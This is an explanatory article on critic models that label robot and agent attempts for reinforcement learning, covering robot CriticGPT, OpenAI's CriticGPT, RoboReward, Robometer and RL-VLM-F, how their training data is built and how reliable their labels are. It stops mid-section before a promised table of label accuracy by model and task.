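# Critic models that label agent behaviour for training: the CriticGPT approach and how far its feedback can be trusted

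## What a critic model does and where its labels go

A critic model is a language model that judges another system's behaviour so that developers can use its judgements to train that system. The system may be a robot arm, an agent that operates a phone or a web browser, or a chatbot that writes code. When the behaviour is visual, the critic is a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text. Developers use critics when success is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, and human judges would cost too much.

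In *Enhancing Robotic Manipulation with AI Feedback from Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used a model they named CriticGPT to compare pairs of attempts by a simulated robot arm at tasks such as reaching around a wall to press a button. They merged short videos of the two attempts into one and asked the model in plain English which attempt was better. CriticGPT outputs a short analysis of both attempts and then a verdict.

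The arm follows a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on observations. An action is a small displacement of the gripper plus a force on its fingers. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. The verdict is a preference label, which marks one of two trajectories as better.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After each action, the learning algorithm receives a numerical reward, and it adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A preference label compares two whole clips, but the algorithm needs a score at every step, so Liu and colleagues fitted a reward model to the labels. This model is a learned function that takes the current camera image and outputs a score.

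Liu and colleagues also had to train the critic. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on instruction-following data, which pairs each request with the answer the model should give. The request contained the video and the question, and a script composed the answer from the simulator's records.

### Why not write the reward by hand

The button task already has a hand-written reward. It belongs to Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks for a single robot arm, and Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, give the formula. It uses the position of the gripper, the position of the button, the position the button should end up in, and a number *g* for how far the gripper is open or closed. While the gripper is more than 0.07 units from the button, the reward is at most 2 and rises as the gripper approaches. Within that distance the formula switches to

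R = 4 + 2*g* + 4*L*²

where *L* equals 1 once the button is within 0.005 units of its target along one axis, and shrinks with the distance still to go. The maximum is 10. Nothing in the formula refers to the wall.

A reward of this kind is called dense because it gives the algorithm feedback to improve on at every step, long before the first success. But each quantity in it is an exact position, which the simulator has in memory but a camera on a real robot does not supply. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025), a robotics thesis with experiments on the same benchmark, rejects the dense rewards as unrealistic for that reason and uses only a signal of success or failure, which the simulator also has to provide.

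Even exact positions would not show whether some goals had been met. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a program can compute an object's distance from its pose, but judging cleanliness requires other evidence.

Even where a reward can be written as a formula, small decisions in it matter a great deal. *RDA* (2026), which presents an automated reward designer, calls the manual process slow, brittle and dominated by trial and error. It shows a humanoid robot that, with a hand-designed reward, reaches a box but doesn't complete the delivery. Meta-World replaced its original reward formulas with a new set, and for years researchers compared results across the two. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained the same algorithms under both sets. An algorithm called PaCo, learning the same ten tasks at once, reached a success rate of 73.6% with the newer formulas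 and 26.2% with the older ones.

PaCo is the extreme case. Another algorithm, Soft Modularization, rose only from 71.4% to 84.9%. McLean and colleagues think the likely cause is the scale of the rewards. The old reward for picking up and placing an object reached about 1,200 on success, while the new formulas stay between 0 and 10 on every task. An engineer could easily treat that difference as a minor detail.

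### From human raters to model raters

The alternative is to have someone judge the behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces this back to systems such as TAMER, in which people scored an agent's individual actions. The method that lasted came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people two clips of one to two seconds each, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the answers and trained a policy on that function while collecting new comparisons. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward. From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, and under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it became a central part of the training of ChatGPT.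 Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) replaced the human labels for harmfulness with labels from a model working from a short written list of principles, a substitution called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two methods. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the AI-feedback policy to those of a baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues applied the same substitution to videos of robots.

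The time a human label takes depends on what the rater has to look at. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair, and a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. That is manageable for a single robot task, but it adds up over hundreds of tasks. Having a person score every step would be impractical, because training can run to thousands of hours of robot experience. Reviewing code takes much longer per label. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced contractors needed a median of about fifty minutes to write one critique. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of a model's label at under a cent.

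The cheaper label also has a different kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while model data has little noise and a lot of bias. Random mistakes by human raters partly cancel out, but a critic with a blind spot mislabels the same kind of attempt every time, and the policy then trains on that mistake as if it were part of the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, treats the swap as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B with the probability that a model does. We then need to measure both how closely the model's preferences match the person's and how the remaining bias affects the policy, because a close match does not show that the effect is small.

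### Two systems called CriticGPT

Four months after the robot paper, OpenAI gave the same name, CriticGPT, to an unrelated project, so accuracy figures for one do not apply to the other.

| | Robot CriticGPT | OpenAI's CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Liu and colleagues, Tianjin University | McAleese and colleagues, OpenAI |
| Date | February 2024 | June 2024 |
| Starting model | LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model | A language model of the GPT-4 family |
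| Input | Video of two robot attempts, with a question about the task | A question and one answer to it, mostly Python code |
| Output | An analysis and a verdict on which attempt is better | Written comments attached to quoted passages of the answer |
| Who issues the final label | The model | A human rater |

The last row matters most. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the example of a Python function that should open files only inside one permitted directory. The function checks whether the file's path begins with the directory's name. CriticGPT comments that a directory with a similar name would also pass the check. A human rater then has to decide whether the comment is right and how much it should count against the answer. Robot CriticGPT's output goes to the reward model without this human review.

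Reinforcement learning researchers were also using the word "critic" long before either system existed. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function, a network that estimates how much reward the policy will collect from its current situation onward. The algorithm learns this estimate from rewards it already receives, whereas a critic model supplies the rewards. The term can be confusing because both kinds of critic appear in the same experiments. Liu and colleagues recorded their robot videos from policies trained with Soft Actor-Critic, and Christiano and colleagues used another actor-critic algorithm to play Atari games.

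### Three routes from critic to policy

Robot CriticGPT uses its critic's preference labels to train a reward model. The critic compares a sample of trajectory pairs, and the reward model learns to give higher total scores to the attempts the critic preferred. The reward model then does the scoring, so the large, slow critic need not run at every step of training. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), from the same month, takes the same approach using general-purpose models such as GPT-4 Vision without special tuning. It compares two still images instead of two videos and queries the model twice, first to describe how well each image achieves the goal and then to extract a label from that description.

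There is some reason to ask for comparisons rather than ratings, since *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that pairwise judgements agree with human ones better than absolute ratings do, for robot video as well as for text. The weakness of training a reward model on these labels is that it becomes outdated. As Lee and colleagues explain, developers usually fit the reward model to behaviour from the start of training. As the policy changes, its behaviour looks less and less like the reward model's training data. Developers can collect fresh labels and refit the reward model, but this takes time.

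Direct scoring removes the reward model altogether, and the critic's own score becomes the reward. In the version by Lee and colleagues, a language model rates an answer from 1 to 10. They do not simply take the number it outputs. They read off the probability the model assigns to each of the ten scores and compute the average

s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

which they rescale to lie between −1 and 1. An answer on which the model wavers between 6 and 7 thus earns something in between. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time to one trained through a reward model with the same small labeller. Since late 2024, according to Lambert, developers have also given the judging model a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular request, so that it can check an answer point by point.

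*SPEAR* (2026) describes a common form of direct scoring for robots, which involves no verbal judgement. A vision-language model turns the camera image and a sentence stating the goal into two vectors (lists of numbers), and the reward is their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. All direct scoring has two drawbacks: the critic has to run on everything the policy produces, and any quirk in its scores affects the policy immediately.

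OpenAI's CriticGPT influences training labels through written critiques, which help a person see what is wrong with an answer. The person then issues the label, and ordinary RLHF follows. This keeps most of the human labelling cost, but it makes sense where faults are hard to spot and an unaided person's label would be unreliable as well as expensive. The critic can still do harm, since a rater may believe a comment about a bug that does not exist. In June 2024 OpenAI said it was just beginning work on using such critics in its labelling of training data.

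Two related uses of language models fall outside these routes. In Eureka, a 2023 system that *RDA* takes as a starting point, a language model writes several candidate reward formulas as program code, and the developers' software trains agents on them and keeps the best formula. The model produces a formula, which still needs the simulator's exact state, rather than a verdict on an attempt. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, a project of Columbia University and the Toyota Research Institute, a tuned vision-language critic steers a robot's policy while the robot is working, so its judgements affect the robot's next actions directly rather than through training.

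The work follows roughly the same order however the labels are used. Developers first collect good and bad attempts and give each pair a label that they treat as correct, called the ground truth. They tune the critic on part of this material and test it on the rest, preferably on tasks not used in tuning. Then they either turn the critic's labels into a reward and train a policy on it, or give its critiques to raters. They also need to check for the critic's errors, especially failed attempts that it accepts as successes, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, even when the score is wrong. Finally, they decide how much of the supervision to leave to the critic and which cases a person should still check.

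## Making the data that teaches a critic to judge

A critic's training data needs both good and bad attempts. Good ones are plentiful because robotics laboratories have spent years recording people steering robots through tasks, but labelled failures are scarce. Developers can easily produce both in a simulator, which is how Liu and colleagues built the data for robot CriticGPT.

### The robot CriticGPT dataset

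Liu and colleagues saved copies of their policies at different stages of training on Meta-World tasks. In a button-pressing task, an early copy may wave the robot arm about, a later one may reach the button without pressing it, and a fully trained one should usually succeed. Running the copies in the simulator produces trajectories across this range, so nobody has to stage failures.

The next step is to pair trajectories from the same task at random. For each pair, a Python script looks up the simulator's records of both attempts, including whether the arm completed the task, how much reward it collected and how far it was from the goal. The script fills sentence templates with these facts to produce a written analysis, and derives a verdict from the same records.

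Each example has a three-part request and a two-part answer. The table below shows an example for the task of pressing a button behind a wall. The question closely follows the one Liu and colleagues print. The rest of the wording and the numbers are invented to fit their description.

| Part | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | Two simulator runs of one task | In one clip the arm goes around the wall and pushes the button. In the other the gripper halts just before it. |
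| Question | Fixed text plus Meta-World's description of the task | The video joins two attempts by a robot arm. Analyse both and decide which is better. The goal of both is to bypass a wall and press a button. |
| Instructions | Fixed text | Prefer the attempt that completes the task or comes closer to it. Describe each attempt briefly, then end with 1 or 2 for the better one, or 0 if they are about equal. |
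| Analysis | Templates and simulator records | In attempt 1 the button ends 0.004 units from its target and the task is complete. In attempt 2 the gripper stops 0.09 units from the button, the task is incomplete and the total reward is lower. |
| Evaluation | A rule applied to the same records | 1 |

The script varies whether the video comes before or after the text of the request, but the answer always starts with the analysis. Each piece of text a language model produces depends on the text before it, so a model tuned on these examples writes out its reasons first and can draw on them for the verdict. Researchers call this chain of thought.

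Liu and colleagues used 21 of Meta-World's 50 tasks and generated 1,500 pairs for each. Sixteen tasks supplied the 24,000 training examples, and the other five supplied the 7,500 test examples.

### What the recipe depends on

The verdicts repeat the information in the simulator's reward and success signal. On the 16 training tasks, the critic can at most learn to recognise from video what a hand-written formula already computes from exact positions. Training it is worthwhile only if that skill carries over to tasks for which nobody has written a formula.

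Flaws in the reward formula can also carry over into the training data. When Liu and colleagues plotted total reward against success, they found that Meta-World's formula gave high totals to many failed attempts, because it gives credit for each step towards the goal. A script that used reward alone would rank some of those failures above successes. Their script also uses completion status, which should prevent the worst cases, but they do not say how it combines the two.

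The analyses have a different weakness, which is that they draw on what Liu and colleagues call "god's-eye view" information, some of which may not be visible in the video. In the button task, the button's remaining distance to its target may be too small to judge from a video frame, and the wall or the gripper may hide the button. Tuning still trains the critic to state such facts. When the video doesn't show them, the critic can only learn to write what usually accompanies a similar scene. A fluent analysis is therefore weak evidence that the critic detected what it describes.

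The language hardly varies either, since only the task description changes between tasks. Both attempts in a pair always aim at the task in the question, so the dataset has no example of an arm that does the wrong task well. A critic could therefore get many of these pairs right by ignoring the question and picking the arm that moves more purposefully. Liu and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores on several of their test sets to the limited diversity of the data.

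Random pairing also tends to produce easy comparisons, because it often matches a beginner's attempt with an expert's. When two attempts are about equally good, the label is 0, and the critic learns little about small differences. The tuned critic did much worse on these close pairs.

### Turning successes into failures

This recipe works only in a simulator. Large collections of real robot videos exist, but they consist mostly of successes. Open X-Embodiment, for instance, pools about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. A critic tuned only on successful demonstrations could give every attempt full marks and never be wrong in training. (For code, OpenAI got around the shortage by having people insert bugs on purpose.)

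In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failure examples from these successes without filming anything new. They took up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, gave them the top score of 5, and changed either the instruction or the length of the video.

Changing the instruction works because a video of a robot completing one task can also serve as an example of it not completing another. In their example, a robot puts a pepper into a pot on the stove. The same video would deserve partial credit if the command had been to put the pepper on the shelf, since the robot did move the pepper, and no credit if the command had been to clean the pot.

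A chain of language models writes these commands. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, receives one frame per second of the video and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state. It then plans four commands that the video would satisfy to increasing degrees, for scores 1 to 4. Qwen3, a small open model, writes out the commands one by one. GPT-5 mini then checks the set. If the scores are inconsistent, it rejects the set and the pipeline tries again. The planning prompt has rules against negatives that are too easy. For example, a command may not describe something that was already true at the start, and the commands for scores 3 and 4 must concern the same object as the original.

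Clipping is simpler. Lee and colleagues cut each successful video at an early, a middle and a late point and kept the original instruction, so the task looks unfinished. All scores follow one rubric, which considers only the final state:

1. No success: nothing relevant to the command has changed.
2. Minimal progress: there is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
3. Partial completion: there is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or more than one requirement.
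4. Near completion: the result is right in place and intent but misses one minor requirement.
5. Perfect completion: the result meets every requirement.

The prompts had to explain the difference between a 3 and a 4 in more detail. A miss is minor if the robot puts the right object in the right place but fails to keep a cloth under it, and major if the object is in the wrong position relative to its target.

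GPT-5 mini also filters the finished examples. It receives the frames, the command and the proposed score, and it must reject the example if the command names the wrong object, the decisive details are not visible, or the score does not fit the rubric. Lee and colleagues then added RoboArena, a set of real robot evaluations in which people scored each attempt from 0 to 100. It contains many natural failures. The resulting dataset has 54,135 examples, including 45,072 for training.

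People checked only the test examples. Each was reviewed by one annotator, who could see GPT-5 mini's reasons for the score, and Lee and colleagues discarded the examples the annotator rejected. GPT-5 mini planned the commands, filtered them and gave the annotator reasons for the score. If it consistently misjudges some kind of scene, the mistake could get through all three stages, and no human checked the training data for it.

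Lee and colleagues measured how much each ingredient contributed by tuning the same 4-billion-parameter model again without it. Each figure is a mean absolute error, the average distance between the critic's score and the label on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Error on the whole test set | Error on RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
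| Without any added negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| No tuning at all | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Without added negatives, every Open X-Embodiment video in the training data has a score of 5, and tuning on that mixture made the model a much worse judge than it had been before. Adding changed instructions without clipping only made it about as good a judge as it was before tuning (last two rows).

On RoboArena, however, the critic trained without the added negatives did very slightly better. The rest of the test set comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so the overall figure partly measures how well the critic recognises the kind of failure that this pipeline produces. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to coverage, because RoboArena has real failures but only one robot platform, and a general critic has to see failures in many scenes. That is plausible, but a stronger test would use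 natural failures on robots and in scenes that the critic had not seen.

### Learning from attempts that nobody scored

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, collected a test set closer to that. It has 976 trajectories from three research institutions, none of which were in the training data of any critic they compared. Their own critic, Robometer, also learns differently from failures.

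A successful demonstration is easy to score frame by frame. If it has *T* frames, one can set progress at frame *t* to

p(t) = t / T

so that it rises evenly from near 0 to 1. This is crude, since a demonstrator may pause or try a grasp twice, but it costs nothing. A failed attempt has no such obvious score. If a robot carries a marker almost to the pen holder and drops it, people could argue about whether it reached 80% or 20%. Few would dispute that a successful attempt at the same task was better. So Liang and colleagues use unscored failures only in comparisons, and build the pairs in three ways.

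Pairs of unequal quality contain a success and a failure at the same task, or an attempt that made more progress and one that made less. Pairs of different tasks contain videos of two tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The video that matches the instruction counts as the better one, and the other gets a progress score of 0 in every frame, however well the robot performs.

A rewound pair can be made from a single successful attempt. The software picks three moments *t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃ and uses the stretch from *t*₁ to *t*₃ as the better video. The worse video either plays that stretch and then runs backwards to *t*₂, or runs backwards all the way from *t*₃ to *t*₁. In the reversed footage, an object that the robot has just put down rises back into its gripper, so the progress targets fall. Both videos in every pair have eight frames so that the critic can't learn to judge by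 length.

Robometer starts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model. It predicts progress and the probability of success at every frame of a video, and when given two videos it also predicts which is better. Training minimises the sum of the errors on these three predictions. The model processes both videos together when it compares them. In the more usual design, the model scores each video separately and training adjusts the two scores to fit the preference. The longer version of *Robometer* (2026), with appendices, reports that this design ranked attempts far less well.

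#### A million trajectories

The training set has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Most are expert demonstrations, including all 45,072 of RoboReward's training examples. About 140,000, or 13%, come from sources that mix good and bad attempts. Nearly three quarters of those are from simulators, by the counts in *Robometer*, so real-world failures remain scarce. For one simulated benchmark, LIBERO, the team created failures by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations and replaying them.

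Comparisons also let Liang and colleagues use messy recordings. Some operators keep recording long after the task is done, which would spoil the frame-by-frame progress scores. They used the worst of these sources for comparisons only. For the others, they looked at ten trajectories per source and marked by hand where the task ended, which took about two minutes each time. Another source, SOAR, had success labels from a vision-language model, and many were wrong. A second model removed 45% of SOAR's trajectories, including some whose task was impossible in the scene.

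#### How well it ranks attempts

Liang and colleagues compared critics by having each one score failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, then checking the order of the scores with Kendall's tau. This coefficient is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

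Trained on RoboReward's data alone, Robometer reached 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward critic of the same size and 0.47 for the one with 8 billion parameters. With the full million trajectories, it reached 0.64, which means it put about 82% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. The gap on equal data is modest, and some of it may come from the output format. RoboReward gives one of five whole numbers, so two attempts of different quality often get the same score, and a tie adds nothing to the result.

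The larger dataset did not help on every robot. *Robometer* reports a rise from 0.40 to 0.75 on the xArm, a single-arm robot, but falls from 0.53 to 0.48 and from 0.65 to 0.57 on the two robots with two arms. These test sets are small, one with 27 trajectories, so the falls may be due to chance.

A further set of experiments removed parts of the recipe. With progress scores alone, the ranking coefficient on the unseen scenes was 0.31. Adding comparisons, but still no recorded failures, raised it to 0.54, and adding the failures brought it to 0.64. Most of the gain therefore came from pairs that software can make out of successes. When the team left out one kind of pair at a time, the loss of rewinding hurt most:

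| Pairs used in training | Ranking coefficient | Score gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Without pairs of unequal quality | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Without pairs of different tasks | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.48 | 0.15 |

On LIBERO, by contrast, recorded failures helped more than comparisons. Comparisons raised the coefficient from 0.63 to 0.74, and recorded failures raised it to 0.92. The same noise method produced both the training and test failures, which probably explains why the recorded failures helped so much. As with RoboReward, examples help most in judging failures of the same kind.

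The pairs are also not enough without a capable starting model. Liang and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter network on the same million trajectories, but without a pretrained vision-language model, and its ranking coefficient was 0.01.

#### Training robots with it

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to train a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The critic supplied the reward at each step and determined when an attempt had succeeded, so a person only had to put the objects back. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes of training. With RoboReward instead, it reached 55%.

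The difference came largely from false positives. *Robometer* reports that RoboReward labelled 51 attempts as successes during training, but 45 of them had failed. Robometer's 18 success labels were all correct. RoboReward often gave a full 5 when the arm had moved the wrong object. Training on changed instructions should teach a critic to notice this mistake, but evidently it did not teach RoboReward well enough for a cluttered table.

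In a longer task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put on the lid. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. The untrained policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often scored that as a perfect completion. Each of these rates comes from 20 trials, so the smaller differences mean little, but a 50-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

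Robometer was also useful outside reinforcement learning. In 100 recorded attempts at seven tasks, it detected failures with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. It also selected useful segments from unsorted recordings, and policies tuned on these segments succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those tuned on the best alternative selection.

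### Failures of the policy itself

A general collection may not contain the mistakes that a particular policy makes, so *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* takes its failures from the policy that the critic will later judge. The team ran the policy several times from the same starting arrangement of objects. Because the policy's actions are partly random, some runs succeed and others fail. The only label needed is each run's final outcome.

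The training examples are pairs of still frames. In some pairs, both frames come from one successful run, between 4 and 16 time steps apart, and the later frame counts as further along. Other pairs match a success with a failure from the same start, at the same time step, and the frame from the success counts as further along. Because the starts match, these frames differ mainly in what the robot did. If successes and failures began with the mug in different places, the critic could learn to judge by the mug's position instead. Thirty starting arrangements gave about 21,000 pairs per task.

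The labels are somewhat crude. The frame from the successful run counts as better even at the first time step, when the two runs look practically identical. They may stay that way until the failing run goes wrong, and the critic can learn nothing from pairs of frames that look alike.

Even so, training on failed runs made the critic more accurate. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, a critic tuned only on successful runs judged 88.6% of pairs correctly, while one tuned on both successful and failed runs judged 93.6% correctly. The gap was wider on pairs that compared a success with a failure, where the first critic's accuracy dropped by 26%. Gemini 3, a general model from Google without this tuning, scored 54.7% overall, where guessing gives 50%. The Columbia team suspects that general models have mostly seen videos of robots succeeding.

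The difference also showed up on a real robot arm. To steer the policy, software samples 100 action sequences and keeps five that differ strongly from one another. A video model predicts how each would end, the critic compares the predicted frames in pairs, and the robot carries out the winning sequence. The robot picked up a Lego brick in 11 of 50 trials without steering, 12 with the critic that had seen only successes, and 16 with the full critic. For these tests, however, the failures in the full critic's training data came from people staging them by remote control, not from the policy itself.

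Steering raised the average success rate across 18 simulated tasks from 43.6% to 49.5%, but success fell on five tasks, four of them pick-and-place. The method is also slow on the real arm, where the video model takes about 25 seconds for each round of predictions on eight high-end processors.

### What each kind of example can teach

By late 2026 the strongest general models had become good enough to label raw attempts directly. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both to control a robot and to judge the result of each action. Although it was judging its own actions, it accepted only 19 of the 264 that people had labelled as failed, the fewest of any critic in the test. An open model tuned on its labels accepted half as many failed actions as before tuning. But the labels also pass on GPT-6 Astra's errors, and its verdicts on outcomes agreed with the human ones 79.25% of the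 time.

The methods differ in which mistakes they can show a critic:

| Source of examples | What the critic can learn | What it can't learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator runs at different stages of training | To rank attempts at one task, from hopeless to expert | Whether the robot did the right task; how real scenes look |
| Real successes with a changed instruction | To check the video against the command | What a clumsy or slipping movement looks like |
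| Shortened successes | That a good start is not a finished task | How an attempt goes wrong, since the robot makes no mistake |
| Rewound successes | That a robot can lose progress it had made | How objects really fall, roll or spill |
| Unscored failures beside successes | Real mistakes, without a score for each frame | At which moment the attempt failed |
| Successes and failures from matched starts | Small differences that decide the outcome for one policy | Mistakes that other policies make |
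| Labels from a stronger model | Any mistake that the stronger model can recognise | Mistakes that the stronger model misses |

A developer who already has a policy and can run it repeatedly gets the most relevant failures from the policy itself. Those failures become outdated as the policy changes, just as a reward model does. A broad collection offers some protection against that, and rewinding and changed instructions make it easy to extend. None of this helps with what a camera cannot record, such as the contact forces and grasp stability that Liang and colleagues give as examples. A critic that works from video may not notice a weak grip until the object starts to slip.

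## Tuning the critic and testing its labels

Once developers have the example pairs, they choose how much of the underlying model to change. Some change nothing and prompt a strong general model for the labels. Whether or not they change the model, they need to test its labels on pairs with a known answer, and the score depends heavily on how hard those pairs are.

### How robot CriticGPT is built

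LLaVA-1.5, which Liu and colleagues started from, has three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers describing its content. A projection layer converts the embeddings into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the text of the request and generates an answer. Robot CriticGPT has the same layout but takes video frames instead of a single picture.

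Liu and colleagues froze the vision encoder, so training did not change its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They tuned the projection layer so that video embeddings would fit the language model better. They also froze the language model's own weights, but added a small trainable correction using low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. When a list of numbers *x* reaches a matrix *W*₀, the model computes *W*₀*x*. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in *W*₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept *W*₀ fixed and added a second term:

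*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

*W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*, and training adjusts only *A* and *B*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *A* and *B* together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, developers can add *BA* to *W*₀ so that the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

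This works only if a fairly simple change to each matrix is enough to learn the new task. Hu and colleagues found that it often is. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices with a full rank of 12,288. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, mostly because training software keeps extra records only for the weights it adjusts.

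Liu and colleagues froze so much of the model to save money and to protect the language model's general abilities from a narrow dataset. They did not report whether those abilities survived. Freezing the encoder may also limit the critic. If the encoder's embeddings hardly differ between a fully pressed button and an almost pressed one, the later parts have little information to distinguish the two.

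### Accuracy on easy and close pairs

Liu and colleagues compared the critic's verdicts with their script's labels at several points during training. They left out pairs labelled as ties and made the critic choose one attempt from each remaining pair, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Each close pair contains two attempts of similar quality.

| Model | 16 training tasks | 5 new tasks | Close pairs from 5 tasks | Close pairs from one button task |
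|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untuned | 0.439 | 0.412 | 0.452 | 0.550 |
| CriticGPT after 12.5% of training | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.545 | 0.631 |
| After 25% | 0.921 | 0.970 | 0.542 | 0.590 |
| After 50% | 0.925 | 0.990 | 0.499 | 0.606 |
| Trained with batches twice as large | 0.939 | 0.972 | 0.545 | 0.565 |
| Final CriticGPT | 0.944 | 0.999 | 0.706 | 0.746 |

The untuned model scored 0.412 on the new tasks, which is below chance. It may have given some answers in an unusable form, since Liu and colleagues mention that it had trouble following the instructions. It also had not been trained on video of this kind. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how a general model built for video or multiple images would do.

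After an eighth of its training, the critic reached an accuracy of 0.943 on new tasks but was still near chance on close pairs. In the second half of training, accuracy on the new tasks rose by less than one percentage point, while accuracy on the close pairs from five tasks rose by more than 20. A developer who watched only the ordinary test would have seen 0.990 at the halfway point and might have stopped training with a critic that could not tell similar attempts apart.

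It is hard to know how reliable the final jump is. The version with larger batches (the groups of examples processed before each adjustment of the weights) still scored 0.545 on close pairs. Larger batches mean fewer adjustments, so close pairs may need longer training. But the table gives one figure per setting and no measure of spread, and scores on single tasks varied a good deal. On one new button task, accuracy went from 0.942 to 0.855 and then to 1.000 as training continued.

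Liu and colleagues point out that people would often call such close pairs ties. An error on a true near-tie does little harm, but a small difference can matter, for instance when one gripper presses the button and the other stops just short of it.

### What an accuracy of 0.999 means

The critic scored 0.999 on several thousand pairs, disagreeing with the labelling script on only a handful, so chance is not the concern. The concern is that the same script also labelled the training data. If a flaw in the reward formula makes the script rank a pair wrongly, a critic that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

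The absence of ties also matters because when a developer uses the critic to label fresh attempts, some pairs will be close and nobody will have removed them. If a third of the pairs were like the hard set and the rest like the ordinary test set, overall accuracy would be about 0.90. It would be about 0.85 if the split were even.

The five test tasks were new to the critic, but they use the same simulator and question template as the training tasks. The held-out tasks that Liu and colleagues name are also simple and involve reaching for a point and pressing buttons, in some cases around a wall. That may be why the critic scored higher on the new tasks than on its training tasks (0.944), when one would normally expect the reverse.

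The result is good evidence that a critic's skill can transfer from one simulated task to a similar one. It can't show how well the critic would work with a different robot or a real camera, or whether it would agree with a person about which attempt is better. Liu and colleagues call for better datasets and tests.

### Asking a general model instead

A developer who prompts a general model needs no training examples. *RL-VLM-F* uses the same two-stage template for every task and changes only one line, which describes the goal, such as minimising the distance between a green cube and a hole.

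1. In the analysis stage, the model receives two images from the policy's own attempts. It describes them in free text and compares how well each achieves the goal.
2. In the labelling stage, the prompt repeats the questions and includes the model's answers to them. It then asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if there is no discernible difference.

The reward model isn't trained on pairs labelled −1. The general model writes its analysis before giving a verdict, as robot CriticGPT does, but without a template to copy. *RL-VLM-F* reports that asking for the label in a single step led to worse policies on three of four tasks.

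The team also tried asking the vision-language model to score each image between 0 and 1, which did worse than comparing images on all seven tasks. On a drawer-opening task, the reward model trained on those scores always output zero, probably because the vision-language model had given most images a zero. Comparing a closed drawer with a slightly open one still yields a usable label, even if both deserve a low score.

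The team checked the labels by sorting image pairs into ten groups according to how much the two images differed in true progress. As the difference grew, accuracy generally rose, and wrong answers and answers of "no difference" became rarer. General models are thus less accurate on close pairs, as robot CriticGPT is, but they can decline to choose, which keeps some uncertain labels out of the training data.

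For the Meta-World tasks, the team made the robot arm transparent so that the model would focus on the object. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it would require editing every image. Hiding the arm also prevents the critic from judging how the robot holds something. For a cloth-folding task, the team switched from Google's Gemini Pro to GPT-4 Vision because Gemini Pro did badly.

#### Label accuracy by model and task

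In *VLM-AR3L* (July 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues measured how much the labels vary between models. For each of ten tasks, they assembled 100 pairs of images, and in half of the pairs the second image was closer to the goal. They counted "unsure" as an answer that the second image was no closer, so a model that always answered "unsure" would score 0.50.

They also tried several prompts. Each column below uses one prompt: a single question, a yes-or-no version of it, or a sequence in which the model first describes both images. The averages are simple means over the ten tasks.

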